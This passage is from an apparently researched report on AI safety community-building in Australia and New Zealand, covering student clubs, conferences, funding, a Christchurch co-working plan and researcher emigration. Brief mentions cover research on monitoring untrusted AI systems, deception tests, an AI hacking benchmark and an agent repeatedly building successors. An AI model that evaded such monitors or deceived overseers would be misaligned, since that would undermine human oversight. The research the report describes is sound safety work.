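| UNSW, Monash, ANU, Auckland | No dedicated group listed | | |

RAID's work overlaps with AI safety but is not the same thing. According to UMSU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development*, the student union's page for the club, it aims to teach beginners to build AI tools, form project teams and prepare students for competitions. It also holds debates on responsible use and tries to connect technical students with those who know more about ethics. A member could spend a year there working on a medical app. The club is almost certainly still active, since AIS ANZ held a careers event with a group of the same name early in 2026, although its page on the effective altruism forum, *Responsible AI Development Club (University of Melbourne)*, makes it look dormant, with visible events that include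 a coffee catch-up from 2023.

VicAI is a general AI club in Wellington with a safety and governance team. In *Why Every VUW Student Should Care About AI Safety*, an undated post, the club describes reading groups and discussions on Māori data sovereignty (the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori), accountability for government algorithms, and generative AI in education. These topics are closer to present-day harms than to the catastrophic risks QuASI covers. The Sydney club has a broader scope than VicAI. USU's *Sydney University Artificial Intelligence Association* describes workshops, hackathons and guest lectures on AI and machine learning, with responsible use as one theme.

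Monash or the ANU may have a small informal group despite the blank row, because a few students who organise over a group chat would not appear on any list. But a first-year student at either university who searched for a group would probably not find one. A student at UNSW or Sydney could at least go to the city's meetups.

None of these student groups has announced that it has closed, but student groups seldom do. They usually end as the group in Uppsala, Sweden, did. According to the list, it became inactive when its original organiser ran out of spare time.

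### Do the organisers gain the most?

The Christchurch organiser called running the course the highest-impact thing they had done all year and said they had learnt a great deal from teaching. They thought it had probably changed their own career plans and those of other students. This fits the pattern among the few organisers whose later work is public, who went on to other work in the field. Castaing led a reading course, then facilitated for BlueDot and, his profile says, began "co organizing TARA". (Hogarty's invitation calls him TARA's founder, but that is Kyriacos's title.) Zac Broeren led a student effective altruism group before he worked for TARA and the Sydney office.

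Organising might do more for someone than attending, for several reasons. A person who has to explain interpretability to classmates will study it harder than they do. Organisers also meet speakers, funders and the people who run regional programmes, and they finish with something to show an employer. They also put in more hours. If the eight-week course asked as much of participants as the 2024 one, each spent 20 to 40 hours on it, while the organiser spent 150.

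But two careers and one enthusiastic account are very weak evidence. Students who volunteer to run an AI safety course are already keener than casual attendees, and some would have entered the field whatever they did at university. Former organisers who chose other careers are unlikely to write forum posts about it. Supporters of student groups cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. However, the survey covered only people who had already entered the field, and "involvement" could mean anything from leading a group to attending its events casually.

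Even if each organiser gains more than each attendee, attendees could still matter more in total. Christchurch's course had one organiser and nine attendees. If half of all organisers and one in ten attendees went on to work in AI safety because of a course like this, the expected number of people entering the field would be 0.5 from the organiser and 0.9 from the attendees. The real rates are unknown, and no student group in Australia or New Zealand appears to have published what its members did a year or two later.

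The group in British Columbia came closest to setting a measurable standard. It aimed to get at least four people working on AI safety within two years, though its founders admitted that their goals were too loosely defined to measure well. They reported a 12-person leadership team and about 50 participants in the first year, but not how many people had changed careers. The group could reach its target through four of its leaders alone, without influencing any ordinary members.

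A usable test would not take much work. Each group could record who organised and who attended, ask everyone at the start whether they already planned a career in AI safety, and write to them all again after two years. One course is too small to show anything, so QuASI, Canterbury and RAID would need to ask the same questions and combine several years of answers. AIS ANZ would be better placed to keep the list, since the student who sends the first survey will usually have graduated before the second is due.

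A group that suspects its organisers gain the most can share the organising, for example by having each participant lead one week's discussion with an experienced member. Some sessions would be worse than if the usual leader had run them, but by the end of semester several people would know how to run the course.

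## EAGxAustralasia and the other gatherings

Students who finish a reading course in Brisbane or Christchurch may have met only one or two people who work on AI safety, and conferences are a quick way to meet more. The largest regular conference in the region is EAGxAustralasia, where AI safety is one cause among several. Volunteers have also held small "unconferences" solely on AI in Melbourne just before EAGx, and researchers run the Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney, which also deals only with AI and attracts academics and government officials.

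### How an EAGx weekend works

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement internationally, runs large conferences called EA Global, and EAGx events are the regional version. Local organisers choose the content, select the attendees and run the event, while the centre provides funding and a conference app. EA Global is mostly for people who already act on the movement's ideas, while EAGx is for people who know the core ideas and want to work out how to act on them. The Australasian organisers give priority to applicants from the region.

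The application form takes 5 to 15 minutes, and the organisers aim to reply within ten business days. They suggest a donation of about A$200, or A$60 for students and people short of money, who may also pay nothing. Some attendees get help with travel, and more is available to those who come from further away.

The conference opens on Friday evening and runs from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Saturday and Sunday. For *EAGxAustralasia 2025*, the organisers planned a Friday fair where attendees could ask organisations about their work and about jobs. They also planned weekend talks on causes including global health, AI safety and animal welfare, and workshops on career planning, giving to charity and writing advocacy letters. Charities host the series and cannot allow partisan content, so a speaker may argue for an AI law but not for the party that proposes it.

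The organisers put most weight on one-to-one meetings. Attendees get access to the conference app a week or two beforehand and write a profile covering their work, what they want to discuss and what help they can offer. They then browse other profiles and request meetings at a set time and place. A programmer from Wellington who wonders whether testing AI models would suit them can meet several people who do it in one weekend. The busiest people will probably be fully booked by Saturday morning.

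Organisers have held an EAGx in Australia every year since 2016, apart from 2020 and 2021. The conference drew 279 people in Melbourne in 2023 and 259 in Sydney in 2024. Organisers scheduled the 2025 edition for 28–30 November and *EAGxAustralasia 2026* for 27–29 November, both at Melbourne Connect, a University of Melbourne building. They advertised an expected attendance of more than 300 for each and billed the 2026 edition as the biggest so far.

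### The price of a new contact

According to *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023* (Fodor and vanessa16, 2024), the organisers received 361 applications and accepted 317 (88%). Attendees reported making an average of 7.31 new connections each and rated their likelihood of recommending the conference at an average of 8.63 out of 10. Direct costs were about $160,000.

Fodor and vanessa16 put the total cost per connection at US$63, compared with an average of US$152 for EAGx conferences in 2022. If all 279 attendees averaged 7.31 connections, they made about 2,040. Spending of US$160,000 would be US$78 per connection, more than the stated US$63, so the $160,000 must be in Australian dollars. At 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, that spending accounts for only US$51 of the US$63. The other US$12 is presumably the value of the organisers' time.

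As in Kyriacos's calculations for the city meetups, a connection between two people can be counted twice. Counting each pair once could double the cost per connection, to US$126. The estimate is still better grounded than his, because Fodor and vanessa16 asked people how many connections they had made.

The conference cost about A$573 per attendee, nearly two-thirds of the A$899 that TARA's pilot spent on each participant over 14 Saturdays. That is cheap for this kind of conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism says its events cost between US$500 and US$2,000 a person, with EAGx conferences at the lower end.

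The conference's organisation became more professional in 2024, with a core team of four working within Effective Altruism Australia, the movement's national charity. According to *EAGxAustralasia 2024 Public Report*, the team spent about 1,450 hours on the conference, or 5.6 per attendee, compared with about 17 hours per participant for the organiser of the reading course in Christchurch. Only 127 of the 259 attendees answered the survey, and they rated the conference 8.72 out of 10 on average. If the rest would have given it a 7, the average for all attendees would be 7.8.

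Only 26% of attendees were first-timers, so most people could see old contacts as well as make new ones. A count of new connections leaves out those reunions. The figures also cover all 279 attendees, who came from every cause, not only those interested in AI safety.

### The Melbourne unconferences

The organisers of the 2023 unconference, who reviewed it in *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference*, wanted to build the AI safety community in both countries, help people make professional contacts, and tell them about projects and opportunities. They timed it around that September's EAGx so that people already travelling to Melbourne could attend both. Entry was free, and people could come for part of the day.

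The 2025 unconference was more exclusive. Kerrison's *Apply to AISUM, the AI Safety Unconference in Melbourne* invited researchers and practitioners to apply for about 50 places and described the selection as highly competitive. Successful applicants had to buy a ticket, at a reduced price if they needed one, to show they would take an active part. Good Ancestors was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it held the money for a project with no suitable legal status of its own.

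*The AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025*, the AISUM25 website, gives a timetable for 28 November with the sessions left blank. Attendees could propose sessions beforehand or over breakfast. Two short talks, by Tania Sadhani on technical progress and Emily Grundy on policy, would give everyone the same starting point. Attendees had half an hour to pitch and vote on sessions, and the organisers would turn the results into a schedule. There was time for three or four 45-minute rounds, each with several sessions at once. The timetable ended at 3.15 p.m., in time for the EAGx organisation fair at about five.

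This format suits 50 people who already know the field. They can learn much of what they want to know from each other, and because they vote on sessions that morning, they can include a paper published the same week. It suits beginners less, since they may not know enough to pitch a session or follow one. Voting also favours broad topics over a narrow problem that interests only three people, although those three could use one of the small rooms set aside for private conversations.

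The unconference took place on the day EAGx opened, so it clashed with EAGx volunteer training, which was due to start around midday that Friday. Anyone volunteering at EAGx would have missed most of the unconference sessions.

### The Australian AI Safety Forum

Community organisers run EAGx and the unconferences, but established researchers lead the Australian AI Safety Forum. The committee for the first forum, in November 2024, included Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute, the mathematicians Daniel Murfet and Geordie Williamson, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors. In their announcement, *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, they invited students, policymakers, lawyers, security specialists and people from industry. They gave priority to people who lived in Australia or had strong ties to it, including expatriates.

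The first day of the Australian AI Safety Forum 2024 had a single programme of talks and panels, and the second had parallel workshops on what Australia could contribute. The organisers based the discussion on an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which gave people from different disciplines a shared text and let them take part without accepting effective altruism's priorities. Weatherall told Nickels (*Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, 2024) that the introductory talks were meant to create common ground among researchers from very different fields.

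Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary at the federal industry department, opened the forum, according to Gradient Institute. It was the final event of an "AI Month" run by Ed Husic, then the responsible minister. The organisers' press release, reposted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Experts Converge on Sydney to Tackle AI Safety Challenges* (2024), put attendance at almost 100 and included Weatherall's apology to applicants who did not fit in the venue. Kyriacos, in *Bridge funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, gave the figure as 90. University bodies provided much of the support, and Open Philanthropy gave US$20,000.

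By the second forum, on 7 and 8 July 2026, Australia had an AI safety institute, and the department that houses it was a sponsor. Like Conroy, Charlton wanted to deal with both everyday harms and the risks of the most advanced systems, but he spent most of his speech, published as *AI Safety Forum*, on the advanced systems.

Charlton also described two of the institute's projects. It is working with the Gradient Institute to study what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, even if each works as intended. It is also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, to study how people can oversee very capable systems and check their work. He expected results from the CSIRO project later in 2026.

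The programme also included a panel on how gender, diversity and lived experience affect which risks people notice, according to Monash University. A software engineer who uses AI at work published an account of talks on criminal chatbots, testing AI agents on long tasks, and whether Australia should specialise in independent evaluations instead of trying to build the most advanced models.

The engineer described an experiment by Lyptus Research, the group that formed at the Sydney office. Its researchers gave an AI agent a fixed budget to create a successor with a better character, then gave the successor the same task, and so on. Traits such as warmth and assertiveness seemed to settle at sensible levels after a few rounds, though the engineer thought it was too early to draw conclusions.

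The other talk was an update on Lyptus's hacking study. With two million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 80.7% of the tasks and had an estimated time horizon of 5.1 hours. When the researchers retried the failures with up to 50 million tokens, the success rate rose to 92.4% and the estimated horizon went past 12 hours, the most their tasks could measure reliably. The retries also gave the model a second chance, so the larger budget does not explain the whole gain.

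The engineer left with the advice that companies should keep testing AI agents after deployment, on the work the agents will actually do, and limit what they can access. The account mentions meeting many interesting people but not a change of career. That is a reasonable result for an event meant to help different professions understand one another, but a survey of who found AI safety jobs would not capture it.

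### Contacts, careers and one funder

The best evidence of whether such a conference changes people comes from two surveys, one before the 2023 EAGx and one six months after it. Researchers asked the same questions of attendees and of people on Effective Altruism Australia's mailing list who had not gone. Across 20 measures of attitudes and behaviour, they found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups changed. For most measures they could rule out an effect larger than about 20%.

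The result is hard to reconcile with attendees' high ratings and seven new contacts each, and several readers looked for weaknesses in the study. One pointed out that only about 5% of the comparison group had replied. Those who did were probably the keenest, and so the least likely to disengage without a conference. Another, commenting on *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, raised the small sample and the possibility that different sorts of people had dropped out of each group. That commenter had attended in 2022 and 2023 and admitted wanting other explanations because the conferences felt so valuable.

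An average can also miss large changes in a few people. If six of the 279 attendees moved into useful careers because of the weekend, that 2% would be too few to show up in an average. Yet the conference would have cost about A$27,000 for each of them, less than many training programmes spend on a single place. Nobody has shown that the conference led to any such career changes. The survey does rule out the conference having transformed most attendees, but few organisers would have claimed that.

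The Forum's effects on policy are equally hard to trace. In the 2024 press release, Sadler said he would love Australia to set up an AI safety institute, and a year later the government announced one. But other countries had already done so, and Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration six months before the Forum. The organisers also promised that its discussions would inform policy recommendations and concrete actions. In *Reflections on the Inaugural Australian AI Safety Forum*, Meister, who worked for one of the sponsors, recalled much talk of Australia acting as a broker between the United States and China but mentioned no agreed recommendation.

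The clearest result of any of these gatherings is Ryan Kidd's grant of US$14,901 for TARA's pilot. Kidd, an Australian with a doctorate from the University of Queensland, heads MATS and has a budget for grants on Manifund. He spoke at EAGxAustralia in 2022 and 2023, with his travel and accommodation paid, and at both the Forum and AIS ANZ's Careers Conference in 2024. In a comment on Kyriacos's *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kidd wrote that students and software engineers he had met at recent Australian conferences convinced him that a weekend version of ARENA was worthwhile.

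He soon gave another US$5,167 to open the Sydney office, citing some of the same reasons. Kidd's Manifund profile has since listed two grants totalling US$5,000 for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. No published source connects his work as an adviser to AIS ANZ with a particular event.

Kidd might have funded TARA without the conferences, since he already knew Kyriacos and the Australians who had been through MATS. But he gave those conversations as his reason for thinking a weekend course was needed, and no one has documented as clear a link between the conferences and a job. Because the benefit came through a speaker, a survey of changes in attendees' attitudes could not have detected it. At A$573 per attendee, a return flight from San Francisco costs about as much as four or five extra places, but bringing over one expatriate with money to give away may help the region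 more.

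## Christchurch: building a community in New Zealand

In March 2025, AIS ANZ's volunteers ran monthly meetups in Auckland and Wellington but not in Christchurch, a city of about 400,000 people. By mid-2026, Christchurch had a meetup group with more than 500 registered members and the network's only paid organiser in New Zealand, and it had hosted the country's first AI safety conference. Most of this happened in the nine months after a one-day effective altruism event.

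### Seventy people at a medical school

New Zealand's effective altruism groups held their first national conference, *EA Summit*, on 27 September 2025 at the University of Otago's Christchurch campus. The organisers invited long-standing members of the movement and people who worked in relevant areas. Seventy of the 80 people who had registered from within the country came. The two paid organisers were a full-time medical student and Ruben Castaing, who had led the 2024 alignment course at Canterbury. They chose Christchurch mainly because they lived there.

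The summit cost NZ$13,241, or NZ$189 per participant, excluding the organisers' pay. The medical school waived the venue fee, and 18 volunteers helped on the day.

AI was one topic among several. Among the 54 people who named their interests at registration, no cause was chosen by as many as half, and AI governance tied with economic development as the most popular. The programme included meetups on technical AI safety and on governance. On the Friday, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors ran a three-hour exercise in which participants acted out *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

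The organisers listed some early results. Auckland's effective altruism group had started meeting again after a gap of more than a year, and the Christchurch AI Risk and Ethics Community had launched. The only new job the organisers reported was Castaing's own, at EquiStamp, which tests AI models.

Twenty-eight participants answered the survey and gave the summit an average of 8.3 out of 10. The organisers had forgotten to prepare the survey link for the closing talk, and thought they would otherwise have received about eight more replies.

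It is unclear how much the summit helped start the AI group. Within a week, the group was advertising a beginners' talk by Emma Humphrey, now AIS ANZ's community lead for New Zealand. This quick start fits the organisers' account, but it also suggests that Humphrey already had a talk ready and might have started a group without the summit.

### The meetup group

According to her Sessionize speaker profile, Emma Humphrey trained in physics and maths and spent a decade in Melbourne, London and Edinburgh. She worked on AI for Britain's Home Office for the last four of those years, including on bias in hiring. Her first talk, listed on Meetup as *AI Mythbusting*, covered whether AI will take people's jobs, how much it harms the environment and whether it will become smarter than humans.

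The group still covers a broad range of topics. On the events website Meetup, its organisers write about biased hiring software, privacy breaches, misinformation and accidents with self-driving cars. They recommend a free two-hour BlueDot course to beginners and link to a petition asking the government to regulate AI. At an evening event in January 2026, speakers gave five-minute talks on subjects including companion chatbots, AI in families, ways of testing models, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read). At a 75-minute workshop ahead of the November 2026 general election, participants looked for flaws in proposals for making AI safer in New Zealand, then went to a pub.

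Evenings like these can appeal to both a parent worried about chatbots and a programmer who wants to test models, which helps explain how the group grew so fast. It also means many members came because of present-day harms, and may have little interest in a career in the field or in the extreme risks that concern most of the region's AI safety groups.

### The first national conference

Humphrey and Michael Kerrison, AIS ANZ's director, organised the AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026 at EPIC, an innovation centre in central Christchurch. It very probably took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. The full ticket covers a Saturday and Sunday, according to *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026*, a listing by the city's promotion agency, ChristchurchNZ. An automated calendar entry of the same title, from Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker (2026), gives only Sunday 12 July. That entry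 dates from a month before the event, so a late change is possible. If the dates are right, the conference began three days after the Australian AI Safety Forum ended in Sydney, which would have suited visitors from overseas.

The first day was for "education and theory". The organisers planned technical lectures, short talks and documentary screenings on subjects from bioterrorism and cybersecurity to bias detection and education. The second day was for "action", with roundtables on problems specific to New Zealand and an afternoon of sessions run by participants. This order suits a mixed audience because people who know little about the subject can learn on Saturday and contribute on Sunday.

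For AI Safety ANZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026*, the organisers sought attendees from research, government, business, journalism and education. A committee reviewed each application, partly to keep out sales pitches. Full tickets cost NZ$200 and academic tickets NZ$100, and the organisers wanted each industry ticket to pay for one academic.

The organisers were most worried about who would be unable to attend. Before the event, AI Safety ANZ's *Travel grants for New Zealand's inaugural AI Safety Conference* requested US$5,000 to bring 16 people at about NZ$500 each. The organisers wrote that the conference would go ahead without the money but remain a mostly "Christchurch-only" academic meetup. Master's and doctoral students often had no conference budget, government departments were cutting costs, and some consultants wanted part of their expenses back. The intended guests included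 the head of security at the online marketplace Trade Me, a former principal investigator at the research organisation RAND, and officials from two ministries.

Attendance at the summit supports their concern. Half the participants came from Christchurch, a quarter from Wellington and only 12% from Auckland, even though the organisers paid for or subsidised flights for 14 people. Without those 14, Christchurch's share would have been at least 62%. The flights averaged about NZ$354 each, so NZ$500 was a sensible estimate for travel and accommodation within New Zealand. It would have covered little of the cost for the listed guests with posts in Singapore and Delhi, if they had to fly from there.

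The organisers probably got the money, since Ryan Kidd's two travel grants add up to the amount they had asked for. In a later request on Manifund, Humphrey said 80 people from more than three countries attended. She did not say how many lived outside Christchurch, so it is impossible to tell whether the grants had the effect the organisers wanted. The organisers do not appear to have published a speaker list or a report on the event, and there seems to be no press coverage.

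AIS ANZ named several results to look for, including two research papers begun within six months by people at different institutions, a new academic working group at Otago or Victoria University of Wellington, and a formal briefing to a body such as the business ministry. It also plans to ask about job changes in its survey. The named results are better tests than a satisfaction score because outsiders can check whether a working group or a briefing exists. The papers are a weaker test, since two academics who have only agreed to write one have arguably begun it. Six months from the conference is January 2027, so it is too early to call any of these results a failure.

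### Members, attendees and people in the field

Almost all the published numbers come from Humphrey or AIS ANZ, and they count very different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 350+, later 500+ | Registered members of the meetup group | How far word of the group has spread |
| About 42 | Average audience at Humphrey's talks over nine months | How many people one speaker reaches |
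| 80 | People at the national conference | How many will give up weekend time for the subject |
| None published | People doing AI safety work | Whether the community adds to the field |

The membership figures are consistent with each other. The group reached 350 members in about six months and 500 in about nine, so it was still gaining around 50 a month. AIS ANZ called the 350 "active members" in its request for travel money, but nobody has published how many people come to a typical evening. Humphrey's total of more than 800 listeners at more than 19 events gives an average of about 42, but it seems to include talks to other groups, so the average is not a reliable guide to attendance at the group's own evenings.

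In arguing for a shared office, she cited an even larger figure, a local AI community of more than 2,500. That figure combines the safety group, the technology association Canterbury Tech and a general AI group, and some people must belong to more than one. Meetup's *Christchurch AI* describes the general group as helping people prepare for the future of work by learning to use AI well, and as open to schoolchildren from Year 6. Humphrey has spoken there about deepfakes and data leaks, but the group's members are only a potential audience for AI safety.

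Eighty people is a good turnout for a first conference on a specialised subject. Ara (2026), the city's polytechnic, reported 120 registered attendees at a sold-out Christchurch conference that March on AI agents, which have much more obvious commercial appeal. Registrations usually exceed attendance, as they did at the summit, so the gap between the two events may have been smaller than it looks, though it isn't clear whether Humphrey's figure of 80 is for tickets or attendees.

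The best evidence of how many people in New Zealand do AI safety work is AIS ANZ's list of 16 travel guests, compiled over six months of meetings. At least two worked for organisations that research AI safety or test models, FAR.AI and EquiStamp. Most of the rest were students, civil servants, or specialists in neighbouring fields such as computer security and the certification of AI systems. Several may do useful safety work as part of another job. But a national search for valuable guests found so few people working in the field full-time that the country's total is probably in the tens at most.

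### A room in Christchurch

After the conference, Humphrey proposed a co-working space. She named two main obstacles to building up AI safety in New Zealand. People had no shared place for meetups, workshops and advice. There were also few local jobs, and people did not hear about the openings that existed. She wrote that several AI safety consultants were working from home, and other people could learn from them only at meetups and an annual conference.

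The consultants are the strongest reason for a shared workspace. They already have work, so they could use a desk immediately and might pay for it, and students sitting near them would learn how people in New Zealand get such contracts. Working alongside others might also ease the loneliness that AIS ANZ's members reported in 2024. A shared workspace would do much less about the shortage of jobs, because although it may help people hear about remote work, the employers would still be overseas.

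Humphrey planned to open on 1 November 2026 in the same innovation centre that had hosted the conference, with six to 12 desks in a private office of about 55 square metres. The lease would include monthly use of an events room for up to 100 people. Nelson AI Sandbox, a charity in Nelson, about 400 kilometres away by road, would hold the lease and run a drop-in service for the public. According to Makeshift Spaces' *Nelson AI Sandbox*, the charity opened a similar space in a Nelson shop in 2024, where anyone could try AI tools for free. The charity had one employee and 20 to 30 volunteers.

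There is no public sign that the Christchurch space opened. Humphrey sought funding for a year's rent and running costs, but by 30 August, two months before the planned opening, nobody had pledged anything through Manifund. Two people had promised to become paying members, and three charities and research nonprofits had said they would use the space. A donor may have offered money elsewhere, but neither Humphrey nor AIS ANZ appears to have announced one.

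Her plan did set a clear test for the space. It needed 12 paying members by 1 July 2027, each paying what they thought it was worth, and would close that November if it was not providing enough value. Few groups in the region have said in advance what result would make them stop.

Twelve is a demanding target for Christchurch, since Sydney's shared office had 17 members after about a year in a city with more than ten times as many people. Christchurch could fill some places with students and nonprofit staff, but students can rarely pay much. Humphrey also argued that New Zealand needed to prepare for its own AI safety institute, which she expected within one to three years, though she did not cite any government plan for one.

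### Auckland and Wellington

Auckland has about four times as many people as Christchurch but much less visible AI safety activity. In May 2026, AI Safety Auckland had 13 members on Meetup, and a second group, for discussing AI and society, had 23. Neither had an event scheduled. The two groups have almost identical descriptions and may well be one group that started again under a new name. The second lists its organiser as "Emma H.", presumably Humphrey, who lives on the South Island.

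Wellington has more institutions to build on. EA Wellington, a group of about 40 people who met weekly, has hosted talks on interpretability and on testing models. Another speaker, who came to advise people interested in AI safety careers, had done a funded interpretability project in 2023 and then taken a programming job at the New Zealand stock exchange. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI and Society Research Group* describes seminars open to everyone and a proposal on regulating generative AI. Its members come from departments including psychology and management, and their work is more about governance than alignment.

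Some of Wellington's activity probably happens inside ministries and university departments, where a search for AI safety groups would miss it. PauseAI, a campaign group, has found less interest so far. Tavera's *Pause AI New Zealand Meet-up* invited people to an online meeting about forming a national chapter, and the event page recorded two attendees.

### One organiser, several jobs

Humphrey launched the Christchurch group and organised the conference with Kerrison. She also speaks at neighbouring groups and apparently looks after a page for Auckland. She works for both AIS ANZ and Nelson AI Sandbox, and proposed to manage the co-working space within her existing duties. Kerrison can help with money and advice, but he runs a network for two countries. If Humphrey took a job in London, the conference and the co-working plan would lose the person responsible for them.

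New Zealand's earlier efforts depended on a few people in the same way. Castaing and the medical student were the contacts for the university's 2024 AI safety course and then organised the summit. Auckland's effective altruism group had gone quiet because its most active organisers had moved away.

The timing of funding adds to the risk. If AIS ANZ's 18-month grant began around the start of 2026, it will end around mid-2027, when the co-working space would need its 12 members.

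The work shows some signs of spreading to other people. A committee reviewed the conference applications, anyone can offer a talk at the meetups, and students at Canterbury run their own events. AIS ANZ also said it intended to hold follow-up conferences elsewhere in New Zealand in late 2026 or early 2027. A conference run by local people in Auckland or Wellington would be better evidence of a national community than another 500 registrations in Christchurch.

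## Who stays and who moves to London or the Bay Area

Nobody appears to have published the share of AI safety trainees who stay in Australia or New Zealand. Programmes count the graduates who find fellowships or jobs, but don't report where they live. The available evidence is a few indirect figures, a few careers that people have described publicly, and the short list of local employers who might give someone a reason to stay.

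### What a retention rate would take

To calculate the rate, an organiser would need each graduate's employer and city 12 and 24 months after the course. The 12-month check would catch people who go straight into a job. The 24-month check matters because many graduates first do a fellowship in London or Berkeley, and a year after the course they may not yet know whether they will stay abroad.

Suppose 20 people finish a course, and two years later their situations are as follows.

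| | Living in the region | Living abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI safety | 6 | 4 |
| Doing something else | 9 | 1 |

The organisers could truthfully report that 75% still live in the region, that 50% work in AI safety, or that 60% of those working in AI safety stayed. The retention rate, meaning the share who stayed and work in AI safety, is six out of 20, or 30%.

The retention rate depends on where people live, so a researcher in Sydney who works for a Berkeley nonprofit counts as retained. A Christchurch graduate who moves to Melbourne also counts as retained in the region, so New Zealand would need its own figure to include that loss.

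### The nearest available figures

The closest thing to a headcount dates from late 2024, when Ryan Kidd, commenting on Kyriacos's proposal for TARA, wrote that MATS had accepted about 12 Australians, roughly 4% of its alumni. If that share has held, about 25 of the 631 alumni MATS reported in 2026 are Australian. Kidd did not say how many of the 12 still lived in Australia, or give a number for New Zealanders.

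Australians seem to reach MATS about as often as one would expect, despite the distance. MATS teaches in English and recruits heavily in a few rich countries, and Australia has around 6% of the combined population of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Four per cent is not far below that, and it is about 12 times Australia's share of the world's population.

Surveys of MATS alumni don't show where the 12 Australians live now. The analysis of the MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 breaks down 106 of the 123 replies by cohort and type of employer, but not by country. A call for applications to the ninth MATS cohort mentioned more than 200 alumni at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British AI Security Institute and METR. Most of those jobs are in the Bay Area or London, so many of the Australians probably live there too, but this guess about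 12 people is based on the careers of several hundred.

TARA's figures have the same limitation. It counts nine graduates with a fellowship or an AI safety role, but that number doesn't show how many of them live in Australia.

The growth in the Sydney office's membership shows that more people joined than left, but not how many of those who left went overseas.

Kyriacos's proposal also names Jan Leike, Buck Shlegeris and Ramana Kumar as evidence that Australia produces excellent AI safety researchers. Kyriacos placed Shlegeris at Anthropic, but Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Leike was at Anthropic, but he is German and came to Australia for his doctorate at the Australian National University. Kumar had already left Google DeepMind, as Kyriacos noted. All three made their names in AI safety overseas, so the list is decent evidence that Australian universities can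 train such researchers but not that they stay in Australia.

### Visas

Australians have an unusually easy way to work in the United States. In 2005 Congress created the E-3 visa for Australians in "specialty occupations", jobs that normally require a degree in a particular field. According to the US Department of Labor, the visa covers up to two years of employment. The employer must first file a Labor Condition Application, which includes a promise to pay at least the going rate for the job, and must file a new one for each renewal.

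The E-3 visa's annual cap of 10,500 does not seem to keep anybody out. USAFacts' *What is a visa?* puts the number issued in the 2024 fiscal year at about 3,930, or 37% of the cap, and notes that holders can extend without limit. *E-3 Australian Citizens*, a guide from Dartmouth, which sponsors E-3 staff, adds that a spouse of any nationality may apply for permission to work. This makes moving somewhat easier for couples, although the spouse still has to find a new job.

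The E-3 visa requires a job offer, so it doesn't help someone who wants to move to Berkeley before finding a job. A more likely route is a fellowship on a J-1 exchange visa, then an E-3 once an employer makes an offer.

New Zealanders have no equivalent. A New Zealander with an offer from an American company would usually need an H-1B, the general visa for skilled workers, which has 85,000 new places a year and far more applicants. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, which could help someone joining an AI safety nonprofit. Since 2019 New Zealanders have also been able to apply for American trader and investor visas, but these rarely suit researchers.

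Britain treats the two countries alike. Its main routes are:

- **Youth Mobility Scheme.** Australians and New Zealanders aged 18 to 35 can live and work in Britain for two years, and can extend for a third. They don't need a job offer.
- **Skilled Worker visa.** The applicant needs an offer from an employer licensed to sponsor visas, at a salary above a set minimum.
- **Global Talent visa.** Recognised or promising researchers and technologists can apply without a job offer, usually after an approved body has endorsed them.
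- **UK Ancestry visa.** A Commonwealth citizen with a grandparent born in the United Kingdom can come to work for five years.

The youth scheme is the most useful for people in their twenties, because they can finish a fellowship in London and then spend a couple of years applying for jobs or working on short contracts. The United States has no similar scheme. New Zealanders who want to work abroad therefore have a good reason to choose London, while Australians with a firm offer can go to either London or the Bay Area.

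New Zealand citizens can live and work in Australia without arranging a visa beforehand, and after four years as residents they can apply for citizenship. Citizenship would make them eligible for the E-3 visa and for jobs at the Australian AISI.

### Four careers

Kidd is the best-documented emigrant. According to TARA's biographies of its staff and advisers, he did independent alignment research for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative after his Queensland doctorate. Besides leading MATS, he co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI. He describes his trips to Australian conferences as visits.

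Employers' names are not enough to calculate retention, as Nelson Gardner-Challis's career shows. He helped organise TARA's pilot and did the summer 2025 round of LASR Labs in London, where he studied how to monitor an AI system with another that may itself be untrustworthy. He managed three teams building tests of deception and related behaviour for a British AISI programme, and is now technical lead at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. These roles suggest he lives in London, but he could do some of that work from Melbourne, and TARA does not say where he lives.

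**Working remotely.** Staff of FAR.AI, the Berkeley organisation, regularly use the Sydney AI Safety Space. They have an overseas employer's funding and colleagues while living in Sydney, and students at the space can ask them questions. Of the four paths, this one depends least on the local economy. It requires an employer who trusts someone they seldom see, so it probably suits experienced people better than beginners.

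Some people stay and start or join a local organisation. Sean Peters and two colleagues, all already in Australia, founded Lyptus Research in Sydney. Zac Broeren went from TARA's pilot to its staff. He had taken his first degree in Melbourne and was studying for a master's at UNSW in Sydney.

Kyriacos expected returning expatriates to use the first Sydney office, but no one appears to have published an account of coming home to a job in AI safety. The nearest case may be Slava Chalnev of Lyptus, who went through MATS and then worked in Sydney. Lyptus does not say where he did the programme, and 12 weeks in Berkeley would hardly count as emigrating anyway.

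The new institute may produce clearer examples, because its agreement with the British institute provides for staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Unlike a fellowship, an exchange gives an Australian official a job to return to after time in London.

### The jobs at home

Whether people stay depends on someone in the region offering them work. In early 2025 Kyriacos called the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence the two largest AI safety organisations in Australia. Lyptus had three staff in 2026. TARA, AIS ANZ and Good Ancestors also employ people, but mostly to run courses, organise events or work on policy.

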